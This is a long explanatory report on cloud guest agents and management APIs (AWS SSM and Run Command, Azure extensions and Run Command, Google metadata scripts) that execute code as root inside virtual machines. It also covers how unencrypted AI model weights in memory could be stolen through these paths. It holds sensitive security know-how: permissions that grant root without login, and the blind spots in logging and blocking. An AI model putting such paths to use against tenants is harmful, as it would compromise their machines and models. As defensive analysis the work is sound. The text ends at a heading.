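# Cloud guest agents and management APIs that run code inside customers' virtual machines

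## What a cloud guest agent is and who can give it orders

A cloud guest agent is a program that runs inside a rented virtual machine and carries out instructions from the cloud's management systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies the SSM Agent, Microsoft Azure supplies the Azure VM Agent, and Google Cloud supplies one called simply the guest agent. Administrators depend on these programs for routine work, such as setting up a new machine or resetting a lost password. But the agent usually runs with the operating system's highest privileges, so anyone who can send it an instruction can do anything on the machine without needing a password for it.

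### The machine and the systems around it

The tenant is the customer who rents machines, and the operator is the company that runs the cloud, including its staff and internal systems. The tenant usually rents a share of a physical server, called the host. The host runs a hypervisor, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as software that virtualises the processor, memory, network and storage so that several virtual machines can run on one server. The hypervisor also keeps those machines apart. Each virtual machine is called a guest. It has its own operating system and programs, and from the inside it looks much like a separate computer.

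Tenants create, restart and delete guests through the control plane, meaning the cloud's management systems and the programming interface (API) used to reach them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running AI models in data centres that the model's owner does not trust, describes the control plane as the interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a machine, including its security policies. Every request to the control plane comes from an identity, which may be a person's account or a role that a program takes on. Cloud permissions determine what each identity may do, and to which machines. These permissions are separate from the user accounts inside a guest, and a person can have wide powers in one system and none in the other.

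A guest also gets its configuration, and often credentials, from the metadata service, an address reachable only from inside the guest. The credentials belong to the instance role, a cloud identity for the machine. With them, a program on the guest can, for example, read from the tenant's storage without a stored password. Any code that runs as root, the Linux account that can read every file and control every process, can use the role's permissions too. The equivalent account on Windows here is SYSTEM.

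The SSM Agent runs as root or SYSTEM, so anyone with permission to send it commands has root or SYSTEM permissions on the machine, as AWS explains in *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent*. A cloud permission can therefore give someone full control of an operating system in which they have no account.

### One instruction from end to end

Suppose an administrator on Azure has misconfigured a Linux machine, and it no longer accepts SSH, the usual protocol for remote login. She can use Run Command, a feature that sends a script through the management API. Microsoft describes it as one of the only ways to repair a machine in that state. Her request specifies the machine and contains the script. The control plane checks whether her identity has permission to run commands there, and sends nothing to the guest if it doesn't. Azure's built-in Virtual Machine Contributor role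 includes that permission, but the Reader role would only let her list the available commands.

If the request succeeds, the agent connects to WireServer to collect its instructions. WireServer is an endpoint at 168.63.129.16, which Microsoft's *What is IP address 168.63.129.16?* identifies as a virtual address of the host. In this case, the control plane instructs the agent to install a software package called an extension, which runs the script. According to Microsoft's *AZT301.1*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, the script runs as root on Linux and as SYSTEM on Windows. It can run for up to 90 minutes, the administrator cannot cancel it, and she gets back the last 4,096 bytes of its output.

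No step checked whether she had a user account on the machine. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the command features of AWS and Azure attract intruders because they give the highest privileges on a machine without requiring a login for it.

The other two clouds use different channels. On AWS, the agent takes requests from a service called Systems Manager, runs them as specified and sends back the results, as AWS's *Working with SSM Agent* explains. The agent needs its own permissions to talk to that service, and on an ordinary AWS virtual machine it gets them from the instance role. AWS's *Learn technical details about the SSM Agent* gives the full order in which the agent looks for credentials. On Google Cloud, the channel is the metadata service. According to Google Cloud, older versions of the agent keep a request open to it and act when something changes, a technique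 called long polling. Since version 20250901, separate plugins under a central manager do this work.

At Google, permission to edit a machine's metadata amounts to root access, because the guest agent can treat a metadata change as an instruction. If a tenant adds a login key to the metadata and has not switched on Google's alternative login system, the agent on a Linux guest creates a matching local account and puts it in a group whose members can act as root, according to Google Cloud. If the tenant adds a startup script, the agent runs it at boot.

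In all three designs, the agent opens a connection from inside the guest and receives its instructions in the reply. Blocking incoming connections, the firewall rule most people think of first, therefore doesn't stop those instructions. AWS's *Troubleshooting SSM Agent* presents this as a convenience, because all the agent's connections are outbound on port 443 and the tenant doesn't have to open any inbound ports.

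On AWS, a tenant can disable the agent by blocking its outbound traffic, because the agent stops functioning when it cannot reach its service endpoints, either over the internet or through a private connection in the tenant's network. On Azure, the tenant's network security groups (firewall rules that Azure applies outside the guest) and routing rules do not cover the agent's traffic to WireServer. A firewall inside the guest can block the address, but extensions then fail, as Microsoft warns in *Virtual machine extensions and features for Windows*. Run Command sends its results to Azure's public addresses. Microsoft notes that if the guest cannot reach those addresses, a script may run successfully and return nothing, so an administrator testing a block cannot take missing output as proof that no script ran.

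### Why clouds install agents

A cloud starts thousands of machines from the same disk image, so some program has to configure each copy individually before a tenant can log in. According to Microsoft's *Azure Linux VM Agent overview*, the agent on Azure's Linux guests can create the first user account, install the login keys, set the machine's name and format its temporary disk, though some Linux versions leave these tasks to a separate program, cloud-init. Google's agent generates a Linux machine's SSH host keys on first boot and configures the network on every boot.

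Guest agents also have uses later in a machine's life. A tenant who has lost the administrator password on an Azure machine can reset it through an extension, and Google's agent resets Windows passwords. AWS delivers patches through the SSM Agent. Google's agent can install another program that collects logs and performance figures. Azure's agent gathers diagnostic logs and passes them to the host, where support engineers can retrieve them if the customer asks for an investigation. Azure Backup also depends on an extension, so according to Microsoft it does not work on a machine without the agent.

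Cloud providers include the agent by default because of these conveniences. Windows machines created from Azure's Marketplace images come with it, although a tenant creating a machine can decline the part that handles extensions. All of Google's public images include the guest environment, the bundle of programs that contains its agent, according to Google Cloud's *About startup scripts*. A machine that a company moves to Azure from its own data centre, or builds from its own image, has no agent until someone installs one, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure Windows VM Agent issues*.

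It is less clear how many tenants know any of this. Wiz, a cloud security company, argued in 2022 that turning on a feature such as log collection often installs an agent silently, and that most customers don't know about it. Wiz sells products that find such software, and it cited no survey to support its claim about most customers. The complaint also applies more to the extra agents that come with particular features than to the main agents, which all three clouds document openly. Still, tenants can hardly restrict or patch an agent they don't know about.

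### Four parties who might use the path

Four parties could try to make an agent act, and they need quite different things to succeed.

**A holder of tenant credentials** needs only an identity with the right cloud permission. The holder may be the administrator in the example above or a thief who has copied her credentials, and the control plane's permission check treats both the same. AWS's *Cloud Administration Command* lists control of such an identity as the prerequisite for this kind of attack on AWS, and identifies the two permissions that matter most, one for sending commands and one for opening an interactive session. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cloud Administration Command* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods, adds the less obvious case of outside contractors. Many companies let a contractor administer their cloud accounts, and an intruder who breaks into the contractor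 gains its permissions.

Tenants can limit who has permission to send commands and to which machines. AWS suggests labelling machines and allowing junior engineers to send commands only to those labelled as test servers. AWS also logs each API call that sends a command and shows the last 90 days of these calls by default. The log names the identity used, which is of limited help if that identity was stolen.

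**The operator** needs none of the tenant's permissions, because it runs the system that checks them. The operator here includes a dishonest employee with enough internal access and an intruder who has taken over the control plane from outside. Microsoft says WireServer's address is safe because only Azure's internal platform can send from it, which addresses the threat from strangers on the network but not from the platform itself. The operator is restrained by its own internal controls, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe are hard for outsiders to verify. They suggest leaving agents out of virtual machines as one way to restrict operator access, though it is unclear how much this helps against a company that already runs the host.

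**A local process in the guest** is a program running there under an ordinary account, such as a web application that an attacker has taken over. It has no cloud permission to send commands, so it needs a flaw in the agent or in the channel the agent uses. Because the agent runs as root, a process that tricks it into running code gains root privileges. Alternatively, if the process can get the instance role's credentials from the metadata service, and the tenant has carelessly given that role permission to send commands, it becomes a holder of tenant credentials and can reach other machines as well.

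**An outsider on the network** has neither credentials nor a foothold, and has the hardest task. The outsider cannot connect to an agent that only makes outgoing connections. The attack requires an agent that accepts connections, a network that lets them through, and a flaw in how the agent handles them. This combination is rare, but OMIGOD, the 2021 flaws in Azure's OMI agent, included one that let a remote attacker run commands as root. Neither the outsider nor the local process needs to call the management API to exploit this kind of flaw, so the cloud's log of API calls would not show the attack.

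### Why model weights sit unencrypted on a working machine

Some guests hold the weights of AI models, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it can do. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI describes weights as sequences of numbers stored in files. Being stored in files makes them easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with research know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads.

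It also makes the weights worth stealing. RAND (2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which costs little by comparison, and needs to know its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to the copy.

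Encryption works well for weights on a disk or in transit across a network, but it stops working when the model runs. To produce an answer, the machine multiplies the user's input by the weights, layer by layer, so it needs the actual numbers. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that training has the same requirement, since the machine computes the weights and keeps them in memory as the model learns. Homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating on data without decrypting it, would solve the problem in principle, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

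A machine with a GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic, also has an ordinary processor with its own memory. The program that serves the model runs on the ordinary processor. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory, reports that with Nvidia's H100 this program handles both the users' text and the model's weights in plaintext, and launches the calculations on the GPU. In a normal cloud deployment the program is a process in the guest, so root in the guest can read its memory, including the decrypted weights. Root can also use whatever key or instance role the program used to fetch and decrypt the files. The operator can read the same memory without going through the guest, because on an ordinary machine, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. A confidential VM, whose memory the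 processor encrypts, is meant to prevent this.

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out. RAND says the largest models are terabytes in size. It considers this an advantage for defenders, because the size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

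## Boot scripts, guest agents and extensions, from 2009

The simplest way to run code in a rented machine is to supply a script when the machine starts. Amazon EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, lets a tenant attach a block of text called user data to each one. AWS delivers the text but leaves the machine to interpret it, according to AWS's *Run commands when you launch an EC2 instance with user data input*. Whether the text runs as a program therefore depends on the software in the disk image.

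### User data and cloud-init

Unofficial Ubuntu images began to run user data as scripts in 2008, and official ones followed in 2009. Eric Hammond, a developer who published Ubuntu images for EC2 on his site Alestic, added the feature on 17 May 2008, according to the site's *New releases of Ubuntu AMIs for Amazon EC2 2008-05-17 (startup hooks)* (2008). If the user data began with "#!", which marks a script on Unix systems, the machine ran it on its first boot. In Alestic's *runurl*, Hammond credits the idea to RightScale, a cloud management company, and says that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, copied the feature into the official images. In *Newbie Questions*, he explained the feature to a tester of Ubuntu's official beta around January 2009.

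These scripts ran as root at the end of the boot sequence. Chuck Short, who worked on the Ubuntu software that launched them, had moved the tenant's script there so that it would start on a stable system. Scott Moser (2009) pointed out in *ServerLucidCloudBoothooks* that a script running so late could not change some settings without another reboot. Ubuntu's next release replaced the old software with cloud-init, a program that adapts a generic disk image to the particular machine on its first boot. Moser, writing as smoser (2010), introduced it in March 2010 in *introducing cloud inits cloud config*. It sets the machine's name, installs the tenant's login keys and runs the "#!" script as before. It also accepts a list of settings, called cloud-config, so that tenants can name the packages they want instead of writing a program to install them.

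At first, cloud-init worked only on Ubuntu. Amazon then included it in its own Linux images and helped make it less specific to Ubuntu, smoser told a reader.

By default the tenant's script runs only once, in the last stage of the first boot, so cloud-init has to recognise a first boot. Cloud-init's *Boot stages* explains that the program stores the machine's identifier on the disk and, at each start, compares it with the identifier the cloud reports. If the two differ, the disk belongs to a new machine, and cloud-init repeats all its first-boot work. If a tenant makes an image of a configured machine and starts ten machines from it, that work therefore runs on all ten. One setting makes cloud-init accept the stored identifier without comparing it. Copies of a machine with that setting skip the first-boot work, which includes replacing the SSH host keys, so they can all have the same keys.

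On AWS, a tenant can edit a machine's user data only while the machine is stopped, and after a restart the new script is visible inside the machine but by default doesn't run. AWS's *How do I use user data to automatically run a script* describes a file format that makes user data run at every restart. On Windows, where programs called launch agents handle user data, a tag in the text has the same effect. The default is therefore not a security boundary, because an identity with permission to stop a machine, edit its user data and start it again can run code on it with full privileges, without an account on the machine. Stopping the machine causes an outage, which makes this easier to notice than a command sent to a running machine, and erases any data on its temporary local disks.

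User data is a poor place for secrets. Any user or process on the machine can read it from the metadata service, and Hammond warned that certain flaws in a web server could expose it to people on the internet. A copy of the script also stays on the disk after it runs. According to AWS, that copy is included in any image the tenant makes from the machine unless someone deletes it first.

Hammond's workaround was a short script that downloaded the full setup script from an address that could expire soon after use. This also let a tenant change how future machines were set up without editing their user data. But whoever controlled the content at that address decided what the next machine ran as root, and Alestic warned that the content could change at any time, even to something malicious.

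### Google's guest agent and the metadata

On Google Cloud, a change to the metadata can alter a machine while it is running. When an administrator adds a colleague's username and public SSH key, the guest agent reads the entry from the metadata server and creates the account, and the colleague can log in without a reboot. According to the agent's README, every account it creates on Linux joins google-sudoers, a group whose members can act as root, so even a colleague who needs only an ordinary login gets administrator rights.

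The entry can apply to one machine or to a whole project, Google's unit for grouping resources. According to Google Cloud's *Add SSH keys to VMs*, a key in the project's metadata gives access to every machine in the project that uses metadata keys, except those set to block project-wide ones. The agent also creates accounts from metadata keys on Windows. A domain controller, the Windows server that manages accounts for an organisation's network, doesn't normally use local accounts, and any account the agent creates on one becomes an administrator of the entire domain. Google advises turning off the agent's account management on domain controllers to avoid this.

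Startup scripts give the same power. The tenant puts a script of up to 256 KB in the metadata, or the location of a longer one in Google's storage service. At boot, Google's software copies the script to the machine, makes it executable and runs it as root, according to Google Cloud's *Use startup scripts on Linux VMs*. Unlike user data on EC2, the script runs at every boot by default, and a tenant can add one to an existing machine. A script in the project's metadata runs on every machine in the project that doesn't have its own.

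Google warns about scripts kept in storage, for much the same reason that worried Hammond. If the storage is less secure than the metadata, someone could alter the script and wait for the machine to reboot. The altered script would then run as root and could use the permissions of the machine's service account, Google's term for the identity behind an instance role.

Anyone who can edit the metadata can therefore get root in two ways. Adding a key works almost immediately, while a new startup script runs only at the next boot. The permission's name, "set metadata", sounds like a right to add labels and notes, so a tenant reviewing its staff's permissions could easily overlook it.

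When OS Login, Google's alternative login system, is switched on, the guest agent ignores any keys in the metadata, and SSH access depends on the cloud permissions of a person's Google account. The agent itself configures the SSH server and the system's account lookup to use OS Login.

But OS Login is itself a metadata setting. According to Google, the agent configures the machine for OS Login when the metadata enables it and removes those changes when the setting is turned off. A person who can edit the metadata could therefore turn OS Login off and go back to keys, unless another control prevents this. OS Login also covers only logins, not startup scripts. It improves the management of ordinary access, since a person's keys no longer sit in the metadata of every project, but the tenant still has to guard the permission to edit metadata as carefully as a root password.

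### The plugin design of 2025

Google's older agent was a single process in which tasks such as SSH and network setup shared state. A change to one task could affect all the others, which made the agent hard to test and extend, according to Google Cloud. In December 2024, Google began installing a second program, the guest agent manager, alongside it. The manager has been the main program since version 20250901.00. It starts, stops and monitors a set of plugins, each in its own process.

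The core plugin does the work of the old agent, including accounts, network setup and access to the metadata. The other plugins are optional, and Google calls them extensions. They include the Ops Agent, which collects logs and performance figures, and an agent that supports SAP's business software.

The larger change is that VM Extension Manager, a service on Google's own infrastructure, controls how extensions are installed, configured and updated. A tenant uses Google's management API to create a policy that sets which extensions and versions its machines should have. VM Extension Manager then instructs the guest agent manager on each machine, which installs and starts the extensions and reports their health and their processor and memory use. Someone with permission to write these policies can add software to many machines without logging in to any of them. However, the extensions that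 Google lists are its own packages, so a policy gives its author much less freedom than a startup script would.

Google says that a tenant cannot disable the core plugin. However, a configuration file inside the guest can turn off particular functions, such as account management, and a metadata entry can bring back the older agent, which does the same work in a single process. Google separates the plugins mostly for reliability. A crash in one doesn't stop the others, and the operating system can limit each one's memory use. Google doesn't present these measures as a barrier against a malicious plugin.

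Since version 20260228.00, Google's guest agent has set up certificates by default on Shielded VMs, which have extra protection for the boot process. The certificates let programs reach the metadata server over an encrypted HTTPS connection. The agent renews the guest's credentials for this connection every 48 hours.

The agent also sends information out of the virtual machine. According to Google Cloud, at boot and at least once a day it records the operating system version and checks for a list of well-known programs, including MySQL, Kubernetes and Oracle Database. A metadata entry switches this off.

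### Azure's provisioning disc and goal state

One of the two ways Azure delivers its instructions is a virtual DVD, which it attaches when a new machine boots. According to Microsoft, a configuration file on the DVD contains all the setup information except the SSH key pairs. Either the Azure agent or cloud-init does the setup, and the agent can detect which of them should. Microsoft's *Diving deeper into cloud-init* explains that a tenant can have cloud-init run scripts at every boot, once for each new machine, or only once ever. When the Azure agent does the setup, it doesn't by default execute custom data, Azure's counterpart to user data, according to the agent's README, which Debian distributes with the software.

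Later instructions come from WireServer, the endpoint on the host. Its address, 168.63.129.16, is public so that it won't clash with whatever private addresses tenants choose for their own networks, according to Microsoft's *Azure IP address 168.63.129.16 overview*. WireServer is separate from Azure's metadata service, which Microsoft's *Azure fabric communication IPs* lists at 169.254.169.254 and describes as a source of facts such as the machine's size and region.

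The agent needs only ports 80 and 32526 on the WireServer address. Name lookup, network address assignment and load-balancer health checks also use that address, so a tenant who blocks all traffic to it loses those services as well as the agent. The Linux agent can set firewall rules inside the guest that allow only the agent to communicate with the host, which should prevent other local processes from using the channel. The standard configuration file turns these rules on.

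The agent fetches the goal state, a description of the extensions the machine should have, from WireServer. By default, the Linux agent does this every six seconds and reports the machine's status at the same time. To add an extension, an administrator changes the machine's description in Azure rather than sending the machine an installer. The agent detects the change within seconds and acts on it. If the agent can't reach WireServer, it logs an error about retrieving the goal state, and Microsoft suggests checking for a firewall or proxy problem.

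### How an extension gets into the guest

Azure keeps extension packages in its storage service, but a virtual machine can still receive them if the tenant cuts off its internet access. According to Microsoft, the agent can download packages and upload status reports through the host, using a relay called HostGAPlugin that it reaches at the WireServer address. The relay doesn't carry an extension's other traffic, so an extension that needs a file from GitHub, for example, requires its own route to the internet.

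Each package includes a manifest, a file listing the command the agent runs at each stage of the extension's life. A manifest published in the PowerShell Gallery, a public library of code for Microsoft's PowerShell scripting language, lists commands to install, enable, update, disable and uninstall. For a new extension, the agent downloads the package, runs the install command and then runs the enable command, which starts the extension's work. When a new version replaces an old one, the agent runs the update command. All these commands run with the agent's privileges.

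Most extensions have 20 minutes to finish before Azure reports a timeout. A failed extension can also block new ones from installing, including any meant to repair the machine. On new Linux machines, the agent doesn't wait for cloud-init by default, so an extension and a boot script may try to install software at the same time and conflict. The README describes a setting that makes the agent wait, but the tenant has to build a custom image to use it on a first boot.

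Most extensions do one job, such as scanning for viruses or resetting a password, but the Custom Script Extension runs whatever script the tenant supplies. It works on Windows and Linux, can download the script from a site such as GitHub, and gives the script 90 minutes to finish. Anyone who has permission to install it on a machine can therefore run any code there as root or SYSTEM.

Scripts like these often need a password or a storage key, so many extensions accept protected settings, which are decrypted only inside the target machine. But the tenant has to put the secret in the right field. Microsoft shows a template that includes an administrator's password in the Custom Script Extension's command and puts that command in the ordinary settings, which are unencrypted. A corrected template moves the command to the protected settings.

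Azure's fabric controller, the system that manages its physical servers, creates the certificates that secure this transfer and passes them to the agent. The agent can request new ones if someone deletes them. Protected settings can hide a password from a colleague who is allowed to view the machine's configuration, but they are weak protection against the operator, whose own systems create the certificates. Later flaws also let processes inside the guest steal the protected settings.

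### Updates and logs

Microsoft can replace the agent's code as well as add extensions. On Linux, most of the agent's functions are in a component called the Extension Handler, which updates itself automatically by default. On Windows, a tenant can uninstall the agent but can't disable its automatic updates. Tenants can decline minor updates to extensions, but not hotfixes for security problems or important bugs.

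Even so, an old version can stay in use. Microsoft says that on Windows the agent and its extensions update only after a change to the machine, such as a new disk or a different size, so an unchanged machine may stay out of date for a long time. On Linux, updating depends partly on who built the image. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux for companies, turned off automatic updates in the agent it shipped in 2016, according to its *RHBA 2016:2891* (2016). Microsoft recommends leaving automatic updates on, and notes that some distributors' repositories contain old versions that may have trouble with current extensions.

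Tenants can reasonably want to check a program that runs as root before they run it, and also want known security holes closed before they have heard of them. Automatic updates close holes sooner but make checking less useful, because the agent that a tenant inspected in a disk image may not be the one running a month later.

The Linux agent has been able to upload its diagnostic logs to the host since version 2.7, and by default it does so every hour. The tenant can switch this off in the agent's configuration file. The agent's public source code lists the files it uploads.

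### Agents in the image and agents that come later

Standard images on all three clouds contain software that can act on a tenant's instructions from the first boot. On AWS this is cloud-init or a Windows launch agent. A separate program, the SSM Agent, takes commands later. On Google Cloud and Azure the software includes the guest agent itself, and all the Linux distributors that Azure endorses build Azure's agent into their images. A tenant who makes a custom image for Google Cloud has to install the guest environment by hand, or startup scripts in the metadata won't run.

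Other agents are installed only when a tenant enables a service, so inspecting the original image won't reveal them. On Google Cloud these include the Ops Agent and the agent for SAP. On Azure they include Microsoft's antimalware software, the extension that Azure Backup depends on, and third-party products such as Acronis's backup software.

Azure keeps two records of a virtual machine's extensions. The model view lists the extensions the tenant has configured, and the instance view shows the versions actually on the machine. Microsoft advises relying on the instance view. But both list only extensions, and an extension can install other programs. Extensions installed OMI, the agent with the OMIGOD flaws, on many Linux machines.

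## Commands on demand, from 2015

A boot script can set up a new machine, but it is clumsy for restarting a failed service on a machine that has been running for a month. Administrators would normally log in to do that, over SSH on Linux or Remote Desktop on Windows. From 2015 on AWS, and by 2018 on Azure, they could instead send a command through the management API for the guest agent to run while the machine stayed up.

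### Run Command on AWS

AWS launched Run Command on 26 October 2015 for Windows machines in three regions (AWS, *Announcing Amazon EC2 Run Command*, 2015). It added Linux support on 15 December (AWS, 2015).

The first version of EC2 Run Command worked through EC2Config, an agent already installed on AWS's Windows machines. According to AWS's *New EC2 Run Command*, customers had asked for a way to make occasional changes consistently across many machines, control who could make them, and keep a record of them, all without giving people full Remote Desktop access.

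To send a command, an administrator picks a command document, which is a template of steps for the agent. She fills in any parameters and selects the machines, for example by tag, a label the tenant attaches. The API request is called SendCommand. The launch version included seven documents. One of them, AWS-RunPowerShellScript, ran any PowerShell commands she entered, and AWS-RunShellScript now does the same for shell commands on Linux. The console showed the first 2,500 characters of the output, and tenants could send longer output to their own storage.

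AWS's permissions can limit which documents a person may run and on which machines, so a company could write a document that restarts one service and allow its help desk to run only that one. This offers no protection if the help desk can also use one of the general documents, which run any command as root or SYSTEM.

According to AWS's *EC2 Run Command Update*, tenants can also share documents with other AWS accounts or with all AWS users. The steps in a document run with full privileges, so a stranger's document needs the same scrutiny as a script from the internet.

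### The SSM Agent and its credentials

Many AWS images now include the SSM Agent. AWS's *Find AMIs with the SSM Agent preinstalled* lists Amazon Linux 2 and 2023, AlmaLinux, Ubuntu Server from version 16.04, and recent versions of SUSE Linux and macOS. It also lists Windows Server 2012 R2 images published since November 2016, most later versions of Windows Server, and some of Amazon's images for container clusters. Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Debian are not on the list, but AWS notes that unlisted images may contain the agent too. A machine made from a listed image may also lack the agent or have it installed but not running, so the reliable way to check is on the machine itself.

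Even a running agent can't take commands until it has credentials for Systems Manager. It looks for them in five places, in a fixed order that AWS sets out:

1. environment variables
2. a credentials file, which on Linux means root's own
3. a role for container tasks
4. the instance role
5. the role that the tenant has chosen for Default Host Management Configuration

Because of this order, if an administrator installs AWS's command-line tool on a machine and saves credentials there as root, the agent may unexpectedly use them instead of the instance role.

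On most machines, whether the agent can be used depends on the instance role. The agent on a new machine is installed but inactive until the tenant attaches a role with permissions for Systems Manager. This protects tenants who have never heard of Systems Manager, but the protection is fairly weak, because an identity with permission to attach a suitable role can activate the agent without accessing the guest.

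Default Host Management Configuration removed the need to attach a role to each machine. The tenant chooses a role for the configuration, and an agent that finds no credentials in the first four places it looks can fall back on that role. A machine without an instance role may therefore still be able to take commands, so a tenant who wants to know which machines can do so has to check this setting as well.

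The configuration also protects the agent's credentials better than an instance role does. Ordinary processes can get an instance role's credentials from the metadata service, whereas the agent stores its temporary credentials in a directory that only root can read on Linux, and only SYSTEM and local administrators can read on Windows. An attacker who has taken over a web application would need to gain those privileges before reading the credentials.

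The SSM Agent also runs on machines outside AWS, such as a company's own servers. The tenant registers each of these machines through hybrid activation, which puts credentials in the credentials file. To stop two machines from using the same identity, the agent computes a fingerprint from the machine's attributes at registration and compares the attributes again when it later requests a token to connect. If they have changed too much, the request fails, so replacing enough hardware can lock out a legitimate machine.

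### Session Manager

AWS announced Session Manager on 11 September 2018 (AWS, 2018). It opens a live shell in which an administrator can see the result of each command before typing the next, whereas Run Command sends a script and collects its output afterwards. The StartSession API request opens the shell.

According to AWS's launch post, the agent creates an encrypted tunnel from inside the machine and the session runs through it, so a live shell needs no open inbound port either. The agent had to be version 2.3.12 or later, and its instance role had to allow access to the service. Permissions can include dates, so a tenant can give a contractor access that expires after one maintenance window.

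Since version 2.3.50.0, the agent has created a local account called ssm-user, which sessions use by default instead of root or SYSTEM. The agent gives this account administrator rights, and on Linux the account can run any command as root without a password. In practice, permission to start a session gives a user as much control over the machine as permission to send a command.

Older versions of the agent created ssm-user when they first started, so a machine could have this account even if nobody had ever opened a session. Since version 2.3.612.0, released on 8 May 2019, the agent has created the account only when the first session starts, and it no longer does so automatically on Windows domain controllers. Uninstalling the agent does not remove ssm-user.

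A tenant can remove administrator rights from the ssm-user account. AWS's *Turn on or turn off ssm-user account administrative permissions* describes several ways to do this, including Run Command. Run Command can also restore the rights, so limiting ssm-user achieves little if the people who open sessions can also use SendCommand with a general document.

### Two forms of Azure Run Command

Azure had its own Run Command by 27 June 2018, when *How to execute PowerShell scripts inside Azure VMs from external* (normalian, 2018) showed it in Azure's web portal and described it as a recent addition. In November, *How to Run scripts on Azure Virtual Machines with the Run Command* (Peterson, 2018) explained its advantage over the Custom Script Extension. Administrators had to remove that extension from a machine before using it for another script, but Run Command needed no cleanup. Petri's *Execute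 Scripts Inside Azure VMs from the Portal* describes a typical user, who can see a machine in the portal but has no network access to it and doesn't want to reconfigure the network just to run one script.

Microsoft now calls this original version "action Run Command". It limits each script to 4,096 bytes of output and 90 minutes. Each script also takes at least about 20 seconds, a machine can run only one at a time, and a script can't ask the administrator for input. A reader complained under Peterson's post about having to wait the full 90 minutes because they couldn't cancel a test script that had got stuck.

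The action form can run the administrator's own scripts or a few ready-made ones. Microsoft's *Run scripts in your Windows VM by using action Run Commands* lists scripts that re-enable a disabled administrator account, change the Remote Desktop port and open the firewall for it, and turn off automatic Windows updates. These can be equally useful to an administrator who has locked herself out and to someone who has stolen her credentials.

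The action form of Run Command runs as an extension. A tenant can remove the extension, but Microsoft notes that Azure reinstalls it the next time someone uses Run Command, so removing it does not block the feature.

A second version, managed Run Command, reached public preview in November 2021, as jaydestro (2021), in *AzUpdate S03E15*, reported. Microsoft's *az vm run-command* now lists the commands for both forms as generally available. In the managed form, each command is a named object attached to the machine, and the tenant can list, update or delete it. Microsoft's *Run scripts in your Linux VM by using managed Run Commands* explains what this makes possible:

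- Several scripts run in parallel, unless the tenant sets an order.
- A script can run for hours or days, and deleting the command stops it.
- The status report still holds only the last 4 KB of output, but the tenant can send all of it to a file in Azure storage.
- The tenant can pass passwords to a script as protected parameters.
- A script can run under a named account instead of root or SYSTEM, if the tenant supplies that account's password.

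On Linux, this form needs version 2.4.0.2 or later of the Azure agent.

Calev (2023) warned in *Azure VM Runtime Team* that a script can still produce an error after 90 minutes even if the tenant has set a longer limit, and traced the problem to the difference between synchronous and asynchronous execution. Microsoft's example of a 100-minute script enables asynchronous mode, in which Azure treats the deployment as complete once the script starts. A successful deployment status therefore means only that Azure started the script, and a separate execution status shows whether the script worked.

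In Microsoft's *RunCommand vs Custom Script Extension vs VM Applications* (2023), Azure engineer Joseph Calev recommends the managed form in almost every case. But he expects many customers to keep using the old form indefinitely, and says Microsoft will continue to support it. A tenant therefore has to control access to both.

### Azure's permissions

The two forms require different permissions with confusingly similar names. Microsoft's reference list of permissions gives Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/action for the action form and Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommands/write for the managed form. Microsoft's guide to the action form on Linux mistakenly gives the managed form's permission. *Running Commands Across VM Scale Set Instances Without RDP/SSH* (vdivizinschi, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, matches the reference list. The mistake could matter to a tenant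 who builds a custom role to block Run Command, because a role that withholds only one permission leaves the other form available.

The reference list also understates the power of the action permission. It describes the permission as one that "executes a predefined script", but one of the predefined options runs any script the administrator supplies. The list has a separate entry for logging in with administrator or root privileges, so someone reviewing roles for administrator access could check that entry and overlook Run Command, which gives the same power without a login.

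AWS tenants can restrict a person to particular command documents. According to Microsoft, Azure tenants cannot restrict a person to particular scripts in Run Command. Microsoft suggests that tenants who need this kind of control use VM Applications, a feature for installing long-running software, where they can choose which applications a person may deploy.

Neither form can run a script across a whole scale set (a group of similar machines that Azure manages together) in a single request. vdivizinschi gets around this with a short loop that sends the same script to each machine in turn, and presents it as a solution for sets of 40, 80 or even hundreds of machines.

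Azure's agent collects its instructions from WireServer whether or not the tenant has given the machine a cloud identity, so it has no inert state like the SSM Agent's. Run Command therefore works as soon as the agent reports that it is ready, and an Azure identity needs only to pass the permission check to run commands as root on a new machine.

### What Google offers instead

Google Cloud has no direct equivalent in 2026. As of 4 August 2026, *gcloud compute*, Google's reference for managing virtual machines from the command line, lists commands for logging in over SSH and copying files, but none for running a script through the management API. The SSH command needs a working SSH server in the guest, so it doesn't help with the broken machines for which Microsoft recommends Run Command.

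Some companies have built a substitute from other features. Kestra, which sells workflow automation software, runs its customers' scripts on Google machines without SSH. Its *Google Cloud Task Runner ComputeEngine* explains that Kestra places the task in the machine's metadata as a startup script and reads the output from the serial console. The script then writes a value to signal to Kestra that it has finished. This suits a machine started for one task, but on a machine already in use the script would have to wait for a reboot.

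VM Manager, Google's service for maintaining the operating systems of many machines, comes closer. Its OS policies describe the state machines should be in, such as having a certain package installed, and can include scripts. One script checks whether a machine is in that state, and another changes the machine if it isn't. A separate program, the OS Config agent, runs the scripts as root. Google Cloud's *Install the guest environment* tells tenants to install this agent along with the guest environment for some Linux systems.

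OS policies are poorly suited to running a single urgent command, because the agent applies them on its own schedule and keeps checking them afterwards, and the policy's author can't watch the output as it appears. However, they give nearly the same power over machines as Run Command. Anyone who can assign a policy with a script step can run code as root on every machine it covers, and a policy that stays in force can undo an administrator's manual repair.

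### The comparison with SSH

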